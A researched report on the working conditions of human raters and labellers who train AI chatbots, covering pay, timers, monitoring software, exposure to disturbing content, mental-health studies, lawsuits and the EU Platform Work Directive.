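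Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60 an hour, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. More of the contractors' time was unpaid, which lowered their effective hourly pay. Among contractors, 56% said they received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Across the whole sample, 53% received no pay for the tests required to qualify for a job. A worker who had used several platforms described passing such a test and then getting no tasks.

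Unpaid waiting also lowers workers' hourly pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. With three hours of unpaid waiting, the rate is $13.59. Both rates are below Missouri's minimum wage at the time, $13.75, although the law may not count all of this waiting as work.

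Only 22 respondents had calculated their own hourly rate with waiting time included. Sixteen of them (73%) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspected they were losing money were probably more likely to calculate their rate, so this figure is weak evidence about the other 138.

A higher minimum wage doesn't necessarily help raters. Kirn Gill II rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri and earned $14 an hour at the time of the survey. Missouri was about to raise its minimum wage to $15, and Gill expected Telus to let him go rather than pay it.

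### Working against a timer

Raters on Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes to check a response. GlobalLogic workers described timers of about five minutes, according to Particle News. A Digitive worker who fact-checked for Google under a five-minute limit said she felt "like a factory worker for knowledge".

Many vendors give each task an average estimated time, and 69% of respondents to the US survey had to meet one. More than half of them thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater who takes longer may lose money. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for five, which cut the effective rate from $14 an hour to $7.

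A former Outlier worker said that some tasks expired at the time limit and paid nothing. In one red-teaming project, workers had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if they didn't succeed.

Google's guidelines for Bard allowed for some of this haste. Google told raters to look for misleading content using "current knowledge or quick web search" and said that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary when judging helpfulness. The guidelines classed the wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*, in an example response about Michael Jackson, as a minor error. That is reasonable for a film date, but less so for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which was the subject of another example in the same instructions.

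In December 2024, Google stopped letting Gemini's raters skip prompts on unfamiliar subjects. The old guidelines told anyone without "critical expertise", for instance in coding or mathematics, to skip the task. Under the new rule, raters could skip a prompt only if a large part of it was missing or it contained harmful content, according to Engadget. A rater with no medical training could therefore have to judge part of a response about drug doses while being timed.

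Google replied that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products. In 2023 it had told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. A rater can judge the tone of a response about blood pressure without medical training. But under the Bard guidelines, raters also had to make sure responses contained no inaccurate information.

Training was often inadequate too. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they were given tasks for which they weren't adequately trained several times a week or more. The survey report says that 87% were "regularly" given such tasks, but this seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that did not cover many of the responses she had to rate. Only 14% of survey respondents thought their employer had made the standards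 for keeping the job completely clear.

### Software that watches the worker

Mercor starts supervising raters before they begin work. A woman whom Dzieza calls Katya applied for a job there and had a video interview with an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. When she got an offer, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

The software, Insightful, recorded what workers did on their computers and timed it to the second. Mercor could deduct time that Insightful classed as unproductive, and workers who stopped typing for a few minutes got a message asking whether they had been working. Chris, the reality television writer, saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task and then disappear from the project the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions, and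 again when he ran out of time, finishing the work unpaid. His recorded times would have been shorter than his actual times, and a manager who relied on them might have concluded that the time limit was fair.

Companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI to do the work. Cox's sources said in 2026 that contractors who review their colleagues' work on OpenAI's projects watch for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable, or to tell a colleague why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reason makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but it gives an innocent worker little chance to answer the accusation.

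Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it removes people once it confirms they used one. Tight deadlines give workers a reason to use them anyway. A retail expert who wrote prompts that a model would fail told Dzieza that her target time dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

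Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for working too slowly. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen didn't respond. The raters' only way to communicate with Google, including to complain about the system, was the comments box on each task.

On many projects raters don't know whose chatbot they are working on. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", and Mercor gives its projects code names. Workers who find out who the client is aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some secrecy is understandable, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of what a developer is trying to fix, but the rules also keep raters from describing their experience to other employers. A Digitive worker complained that nondisclosure agreements hurt people's résumés, and Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry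 since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters "can't demand what they're worth" unless they can prove what work they have done.

### Projects that stop without notice

Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. On her next project, tasks arrived irregularly, and people dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. A third project was much like the first but harder. It allowed no extra time per task and paid $8 an hour less.

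Dzieza traces this pattern to the way developers buy data. A developer might find that its model is weak at chemistry and ask a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the project pauses while the developer tests how it affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. If the developer instead decides it has enough data or moves to another vendor, the chemists have no work. Vendors often get little warning, but they pass nearly all the uncertainty on to the workers because keeping an idle contractor on the list costs them nothing.

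Pay can fall even when the work stays the same. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It invited them to a new project, Nova, where they found the same work at $16 an hour. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit there at that rate, but that people already on the project could continue.

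In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Some people on the platform run by Surge AI learn that they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks, which happens often enough that workers call it "the dash of death".

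Higher pay doesn't seem to bring more job security. Uber now supplies contractors to train Google's AI, and four of them described the job in *High pay, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026), a Business Insider article. All four said it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had done. But the workers also complained of long hours and unexplained dismissals, and two had recently lost the job.

Mercor told Dzieza that this is project work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The contracts probably do say that the work can stop at any time. But Mercor had told workers on the Instagram project that it would run until the end of the year, so some of them had reason to expect the work to last.

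### Why people stay

Many raters like the work itself and would keep doing it if the pay and conditions improved. Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, where she wrote prompts, ideal responses and checklists for grading them, and said it was "like having a real job". A GlobalLogic worker was proud of having learnt to judge a model's accuracy, tone and grammar, until the company moved her to different tasks every day. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a writer Google's contractors recruited for its chatbot, told The Christian Science Monitor he was excited to help shape how information is "sourced and framed". In March 2024, some people on that project moved to employee contracts with health benefits.

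For some raters, working from home matters even more than how interesting the work is. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania who cannot afford childcare rates content while her daughter plays or naps. Another worker, on a Google project, went back to online work to avoid catching COVID again after getting it three times at an on-campus job, with worse long-term symptoms each time. For people like them, a badly paid job at home may be better than any alternative, which makes it harder to leave when a vendor cuts their pay rate.

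About a third of the survey's respondents had a disability. Of the 42 who answered a question about job adjustments, such as extra time for a task, three had one.

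## What does reading harmful content do to raters, and what protects them?

Some rating jobs consist almost entirely of reading about abuse and violence. The best-known example is the work Kenyans did in 2021 and 2022 for the filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, draws on hundreds of pages of documents from OpenAI and its vendor, Sama, and on interviews with four workers. The documents are good evidence about the contracts, but the account of what the job was like relies mostly on the workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their livelihoods.

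### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

Sama is a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data and markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers formed three teams, one for each subject. From November, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to its filter and its efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

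A careful labeller has to read a whole passage rather than skim it for forbidden words, because the right label can depend on a detail near the end. One worker had to label an explicit story in which a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that records her question contains no answer.

One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a passage about bestiality in front of a child. He read similar passages all week, and by Friday, he said, "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture". All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

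The workers and the two companies gave different accounts of the conditions.

| | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for most, up to $2 for senior staff who checked labels | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | OpenAI understood that Sama offered individual counselling |

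Most of the workers were junior labellers with a basic salary of about $170 a month. They also got a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and could earn commission for accuracy and speed. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the people who checked the labels. It declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its pay range.

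The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so the quota makes a large difference to the work. A worker has almost eight minutes for each passage at 70 a shift, but just over two minutes at 250. Reading 500 words takes about that long, without any time to think about the label.

The two accounts of counselling may both be partly true. The workers said sessions were rare because of pressure to be more productive, so they could have had a right to therapy but no time to use it. But one worker also said that Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions, which contradicts the company's account. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. It didn't mention any attempt to check this in its statement.

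In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images in a pilot for a separate OpenAI project. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, and others showed rape, bestiality or graphic deaths. Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent further instructions referring to "some illegal categories" after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child abuse and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it could not confirm what the files showed because it had not opened them.

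Sama ended the pilot and cancelled the text contracts eight months early. It gave the images as its reason, and said it had dismissed the staff who accepted the request without proper vetting. The four workers said their managers instead attributed the decision to a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, where moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. TIME published the investigation on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work", which is consistent with either explanation.

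The cancellation spared the workers from reading more of the text but cost them money. Sama moved most of them to lower-paid work without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. For a junior labeller, losing the bonus alone would have cut monthly pay from about $240 to $170. One worker recalled that when managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, "we replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up all work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, with the loss of some 200 jobs in Nairobi.

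### Later accounts from Google and xAI projects

Rachael Sawyer, the Google rater who described the change in the rules on slurs, had answered a recruiter's message about a job as a "writing analyst". Bansal reports that Sawyer began with summaries of meeting notes and chats and only occasionally had to flag violent or sexual material, but that over time flagging it became her whole job. She said that nobody had warned her or asked her to sign a consent form, and that neither the job title nor the description mentioned moderation. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. She said that the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer gave her no mental health support for them.

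GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said, as it usually does, that suppliers employ the raters. Workers in the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity also reported little or no access to mental health benefits.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a waiver that xAI sent in spring 2025 to the team that trains its chatbot, Grok. The company warned that the job would involve violent and sexual content that might traumatise team members or cause "psychological stress". Over the next few months, they heard sexually explicit conversations between users and the chatbot, including some recorded in Tesla cars. xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching Grok to produce it, but two people said this had changed by the summer. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters.

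Reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 said they had encountered sexually explicit material, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some workers also came across AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One former worker quit because of the amount of upsetting material, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. People who talk to reporters aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from these interviews how common the exposure is.

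*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a larger survey of 134 data workers in Kenya who belonged to a local collective's messaging channel. Of these, 89 had been exposed to graphic content, and 60 saw it every day. The most common salary was $200 to $300 a month, and workers with more exposure did not earn consistently more, so a bonus like Sama's may be unusual. Fifty-one respondents said they had worked for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. But half the sample did content moderation, many did several kinds of work at once, and the survey didn't cover symptoms.

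### What studies of moderators have found

Most clinical and survey research on disturbing material is about social media moderators, who decide whether to remove what users post. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who compare a chatbot's responses.

The most thorough clinical study is *I've Seen Enough*, by Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the Seattle area: 19 moderators, and 26 data labellers or technical support staff who did not expect to see distressing content. Interviewers with clinical training assessed the Seattle group for psychiatric disorders, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

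| | International moderators | US moderators | US labellers and support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | Not measured | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | Not measured | 16% | 0% |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | Not measured | 58% | 27% |
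| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 69% | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18% | 11% | 38% |

PTSD looks much more common in the questionnaires than in the interviews. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one of them with current PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues note that the moderators' rates are far higher than those in the general population, where at most about 10% of people have major depression in a given year. But 31% of the ordinary labellers also scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression, so much of that gap may not be due to disturbing content.

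The comparison within the Seattle group is fairer, since the moderators and the others had similar ages, incomes and hours. The two groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaires for PTSD and depression, but they did in the interviews. The groups were so small, though, that the result for current mood disorders depends on three moderators. Three months later the groups no longer differed in depression, though interviewers still found more severe PTSD symptoms among the moderators. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of their past depression may have begun before then.

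For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one entertainment company. The high response rate makes it less likely that only the unhappiest replied. On a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. A third had scores that suggest clinical depression. In a previous anonymous survey of moderators, the figures for distress and depression were 35% and 48%, respectively.

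The two research groups disagree about how much the amount of disturbing content matters. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who met distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale than those who met it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and hours of exposure, but most of their moderators saw distressing material for about four hours a day or less, so the study could show little about the effect of longer exposure. Spence and DeMarco's result is also limited because they asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more content distressing.

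Working conditions also seem to matter. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness were more depressed. In the international sample, those who had talked about the job with fewer people had worse symptoms. This could be a problem for raters, many of whom have signed nondisclosure agreements, though people may also talk less when they feel worse.

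### Reading text and provoking a model

These rates probably overstate the risk for a typical rater, who compares responses to ordinary questions and may rarely see anything disturbing. They are more relevant to people like the Sama workers, but those who worked on the filter read text, while the moderators in these studies saw many photographs and videos. Text may be less shocking, but a reader can still picture what it describes, as the man with recurring visions did. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, international moderators who had experienced trauma had more severe PTSD symptoms if they tended to think in mental images. That makes harm from text plausible, but it doesn't show how common it is.

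The closest evidence comes from DeepMind, which hired people to rate the toxicity of text written by language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 30% of these raters said the work had affected their wellbeing much more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32% said a bit more negatively. About 26% saw no difference, and 11% said the effect was smaller. Raters answered the question about every two and three-quarter hours of work, and the researchers counted each person's worst answer. The figures therefore describe raters' worst moments on the job and don't measure illness.

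Unlike moderators and ordinary raters, red teamers have to invent harmful requests. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this adds a different kind of risk. A red teamer might spend a day writing as a white supremacist to see whether the model will produce similar content, then feel guilty when it does. One content worker called the work "scarring their brain for money". In interviews that the paper cites, red teamers described guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves.

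They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when participants communicated with her only by text. This supports the idea that people can react to harming something artificial, but the study measured stress only during an experiment and provides little evidence about the effects of months of red teaming. Pendse and colleagues' comparison with soldiers who have killed is much more distant.

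Some red teamers have reported few problems. Participants in Anthropic's red-teaming study generally felt positive about the task, though they could choose topics within their own tolerance. DeepMind asked raters about their wellbeing in two red-teaming pilots for its chatbot Sparrow, one with 20 raters and one with 100. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that seven people said the task had affected them less than similar work without harmful language, and seven said it had affected them about the same. All the others thought they hadn't seen any harmful language. The pilots were therefore reassuring about Sparrow's responses, but they couldn't show how people cope when a model does produce the harmful language they ask for.

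### Which protections work?

Warnings and the right to refuse are among the most common protections. *VPA-Guard* (2026), which built a dataset of attacks on video generators, told reviewers about the content in advance and let them pause, skip items or withdraw at any time. *SURE* (2026) describes another safety dataset, whose developers asked a vendor to warn its workers. These are sensible minimum standards, but neither paper reports whether the measures reduced distress.

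Whether raters can really refuse work also depends on what they could lose by refusing. A junior Sama labeller who asked for different work would probably have lost the $70 bonus. An xAI employee could decline to sign the waiver, but might reasonably have worried about losing their job. Raters for Sparrow could read a conversation before deciding whether to rate it. This gave them a real choice about continuing, but didn't spare them from reading any harmful content in it.

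The reasoning for limiting exposure is stronger than the evidence that it works. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends that people who label hateful text do so for no more than three hours a day, take regular breaks and meet to discuss any distress. It says these precautions are enough to protect their mental health, but cites no test of this. Gauthier and colleagues' international moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and nearly half still scored past the cut-off for depression. A three-hour limit therefore isn't clearly safe, though it is surely better than nine hours of exposure.

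Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating people between types of content, with compulsory breaks, and cite earlier work on other high-exposure jobs. Gauthier and colleagues suggest moving moderators to other work for weeks or months at a time. Neither study compared people who rotated with people who didn't. Rotation could also expose raters who never agreed to read harmful content, unless the vendor asks for consent before each move.

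*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. These methods should help people who review a chatbot's images, but they are hard to apply to text because a person has to read a passage to label it. *SURE* tried to reduce exposure by having language models write part of the dataset, but did not measure the effect on workers.

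Measures meant to help moderators can also increase their stress. In another experiment that Savio and colleagues describe, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring images during their breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

Counselling has mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but were not significantly less distressed overall. Most respondents said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. But moderators chose whether to use it, and those in worse condition may have been more likely to do so, which would hide some of the benefit.

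Nearly a third of the moderators surveyed had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the others. Counsellors who do not report to managers might help, particularly where workers fear losing their place on a project. The survey can't establish this, because distress could also make people more suspicious. None of these studies compared independent counselling with a service run by the employer.

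Savio and colleagues tested a training programme at TaskUs, the outsourcing company where they work. It taught 311 moderators, during paid time, how to calm themselves and cope with stress. The moderators' average score for secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.5 at five to ten months. Among the 131 who completed a third survey, at 11 to 16 months, the average was 21.2. Burnout and resilience worsened slightly.

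The study had no comparison group, so the scores might have stayed flat without the training. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that predict trouble with the work. The 131 people who completed a third survey had an average starting score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the other 180, calculated from the study's figures. Some of those 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have quit or stopped responding because they were struggling. The training may help protect people, but this study is weak evidence that it does.

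Nearly all the protections for red teamers are still proposals. Pendse and colleagues borrow ideas from actors, therapists and war photographers. One is "de-roling", in which an actor deliberately steps out of a part after a performance. A red teamer might use a separate computer account for attacks, then discuss with colleagues how it felt to succeed. Pendse and colleagues also suggest varied assignments and staff who understand the work and can spot distress. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do red teaming and similar safety work, calls for support suited to each individual, from recruitment onwards. These ideas are plausible and mostly cheap, but nobody seems to have tested them on red teamers.

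In their own standards, developers mainly promise what others will provide. OpenAI says in its description of its external red teaming that participants should have mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. It had expected Sama to provide much the same, apart from the pay, but the workers' accounts suggest that some of it never reached them. When TIME asked Facebook about moderators paid $1.50 an hour, the company said it requires its vendors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". Without inspections or published results, no one can tell whether a vendor meets such a standard.

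Academic projects are not much more open. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two works that mentioned emotional support for the people who labelled the text, and five that mentioned paying them.

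## What have workers, courts and governments done about the conditions?

In July 2023, former Sama workers who had labelled text for ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate their working conditions and regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. A petition can lead to an inquiry or a new law, but it can't award anyone back pay or therapy. Parliament could regulate Sama's Nairobi offices much more easily than it could affect what OpenAI, in San Francisco, paid.

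### Organising in Kenya and the United States

Kenyan workers now have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to label pornography by day and then work a second job writing the messages of supposed AI sex chatbots. The association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to strict nondisclosure agreements, which make it hard for workers to bargain because they aren't allowed to describe their conditions. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events yet, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories.

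In the United States, Google's contracted raters organised through the Alphabet Workers Union. Appen fired several raters who had been organising or speaking out about conditions. According to Privacy International's *Hidden humans make artificial intelligence*, which summarises a 2023 Atlantic article, Appen reversed the dismissals after the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise.

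Not every rater could repeat that quick and complete win. The federal law protects employees, not independent contractors, so a contractor whom Mercor dropped for organising would first have to prove they were really an employee. The board also had no power to keep the work at Appen when Google ended its contract with the company in 2024.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity therefore address their demands to AI companies as well as vendors. They want these companies to treat raters as skilled workers and to let them act collectively and bargain without fear of breaching a nondisclosure agreement. In their survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Workers with such worries have a strong reason to organise, but losing a job over it would also hurt them more than workers who are financially secure.

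### Lawsuits over pay and status

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI's Outlier platform, sued the company in San Francisco on behalf of everyone in the same position. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his claim that Outlier recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused payment when a project ran past its time limit. He also alleged that software took regular screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale AI moved people to lower-paid projects without notice, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers.

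McKinney argued that these controls made the workers employees. California's "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

1. The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
2. The work falls outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A platform can point out that its raters choose their own hours, but this only helps with the first condition. The second is a serious problem for a company like Scale AI, which sells labelled data and ratings, because it is hard to argue that the people who produce them work outside its business.

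Scale AI disputed the claims, saying that it complied with the law and that workers could opt out of tasks and use wellness programmes, according to the Computerworld article *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*. The company later agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. Preliminary approval lets the parties notify the people covered, who can object before the court decides on final approval.

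The settlement covers people who worked as Scale AI "contributors" while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including those who came through the staffing firm HireArt. People who did the same tasks in Texas or Kenya would get nothing. If 10,000 people shared the money, they would get an average of $1,250 each before legal fees.

Because the parties settled, the case doesn't establish that raters are employees, even in California. King & Siegel, a law firm looking for clients with similar claims, takes the settlement as a sign that Scale AI would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but a company may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

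The federal government has done less. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI labor lawsuit department of labor drops its investigation*. The same article describes another suit, by a woman who said that even as a full-time employee she got no meal or rest breaks and the company discouraged her from recording overtime. If she is right, raters who gained employee rights might still have to go to court to enforce them.

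Other vendors face similar claims. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* says the firm sued Surge AI in the same San Francisco court in May 2025, alleging that the company deliberately misclassified its workers and failed to pay the minimum wage, overtime, training time and expenses. Clarkson represents the workers, so its page gives only their side.

Contractors have also sued Mercor over their employment status. Mercor calls the jobs project work, but under the ABC test that label matters less than how much control the company has. Its monitoring software makes it hard to argue that the contractors run independent businesses.

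### Claims for psychological harm

Six people who trained models on Outlier filed a class action in January 2025, alleging that "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" material caused them severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*. Some of the work involved writing violent and abusive prompts. The $12.5 million settlement concerned wages and hours, so it doesn't resolve this claim.

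Scale AI cited opt-outs and wellness programmes in its reply to McKinney, and the dispute is partly about whether people could use them without losing work. Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, written for employers, accepts that labelling traumatic content "over and over and over" could create an unsafe workplace.

Employee status could make a claim like this harder in one respect. In the United States, employees injured at work usually claim through workers' compensation, insurance that pays without proof of fault, and in return they can't sue their employer for negligence. Contractors aren't covered but can sue. Raters who argue that they were employees all along may therefore recover unpaid wages but lose the chance of larger damages for trauma.

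### Which company is the employer?

All these cases target the company that recruited the workers. Holding the developer responsible is much harder, because OpenAI or Google can say that it bought a service and did not employ the workers. Yet the developer decides what kind of text the raters read and often sets the budget for their pay.

Two people who moderated TikTok videos for vendors sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. They said that graphic videos kept turning up in queues that were supposed to be free of them, so they couldn't take a proper break, and that ByteDance's strict productivity standards made the harm worse. ByteDance replied that it couldn't be liable for injuries covered by workers' compensation. It also said the moderators had not shown that it "prevented their employers from implementing the safety measures they propose", Courthouse News reports. Judge Vince Chhabria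 dismissed their unfair-competition claim.

TikTok also tried to use an arbitration agreement between Velez, one of the moderators, and her employer, Telus, to have an arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration at all. Chhabria ruled that the clause giving an arbitrator that decision did not cover disputes with companies that hadn't signed the agreement. According to Courthouse News, he said TikTok's argument would lead to absurd results, such as letting someone who assaulted Velez after a shift use her contract with Telus to keep the case away from a judge. The defendants relied on this vendor's contract even though they had answered the moderators' requests for safer work by saying the vendors were the real employers.

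Kenyan courts have been more willing to hear claims against the vendor's client. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook moderators hired through outsourcing companies could sue Meta in Kenya. The ruling concerned jurisdiction and didn't decide whether Meta owed them anything, but it let them pursue the company with the most money and the most control over the work.

A bill in Kenya's Senate that same year proposed nearly the opposite of what the Sama workers had asked for. It would have made the outsourcing company, not its client, answerable for workers' employment claims. This would have given workers a clear defendant and might have attracted foreign clients who worry about being sued. But workers like the Sama labellers could then have claimed only against Sama, even if the client had chosen the texts and agreed a price that left little for counselling.

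### What the EU directive requires

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive makes three main changes, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli both work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection.

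- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.
- The platform must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or fire them.
- The platform must consult workers' representatives before it changes these systems, and give workers a private channel in which to communicate and organise.

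Raters would benefit from all three, particularly those who now lose their work without explanation. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This should stop platforms from using software to guess whether a rater is bored or upset, but it might also rule out automated checks for distress among people who label harmful text.

The presumption of employment is weaker than it looks. *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that earlier drafts listed concrete signs of control, but the final text leaves governments to define them. Countries might therefore differ on whether screenshots and target times count as control or as ordinary checks on a freelancer's work.

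The directive applies to work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. It would probably cover someone in Spain who rates responses through a California platform, but not someone in Kenya who rates them for a European company. People whom a vendor already employs would gain little from the presumption. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 outsourcing companies that label data or moderate content. Of these, 80% appeared to do all their work in the Global South, so the directive does not cover most of the companies' workers.

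Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, even if they are based elsewhere, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). This could give European governments a reliable count of the raters in their countries who work through platforms, which nobody has now.

Long chains of subcontractors could still weaken the rules. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal to ban German food delivery platforms from getting couriers through other companies and make them employ couriers directly. A similar rule for raters would require GlobalLogic to hire the people it now gets through staffing firms such as Digitive, but Google would still be a client, not their employer.

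### A missed deadline

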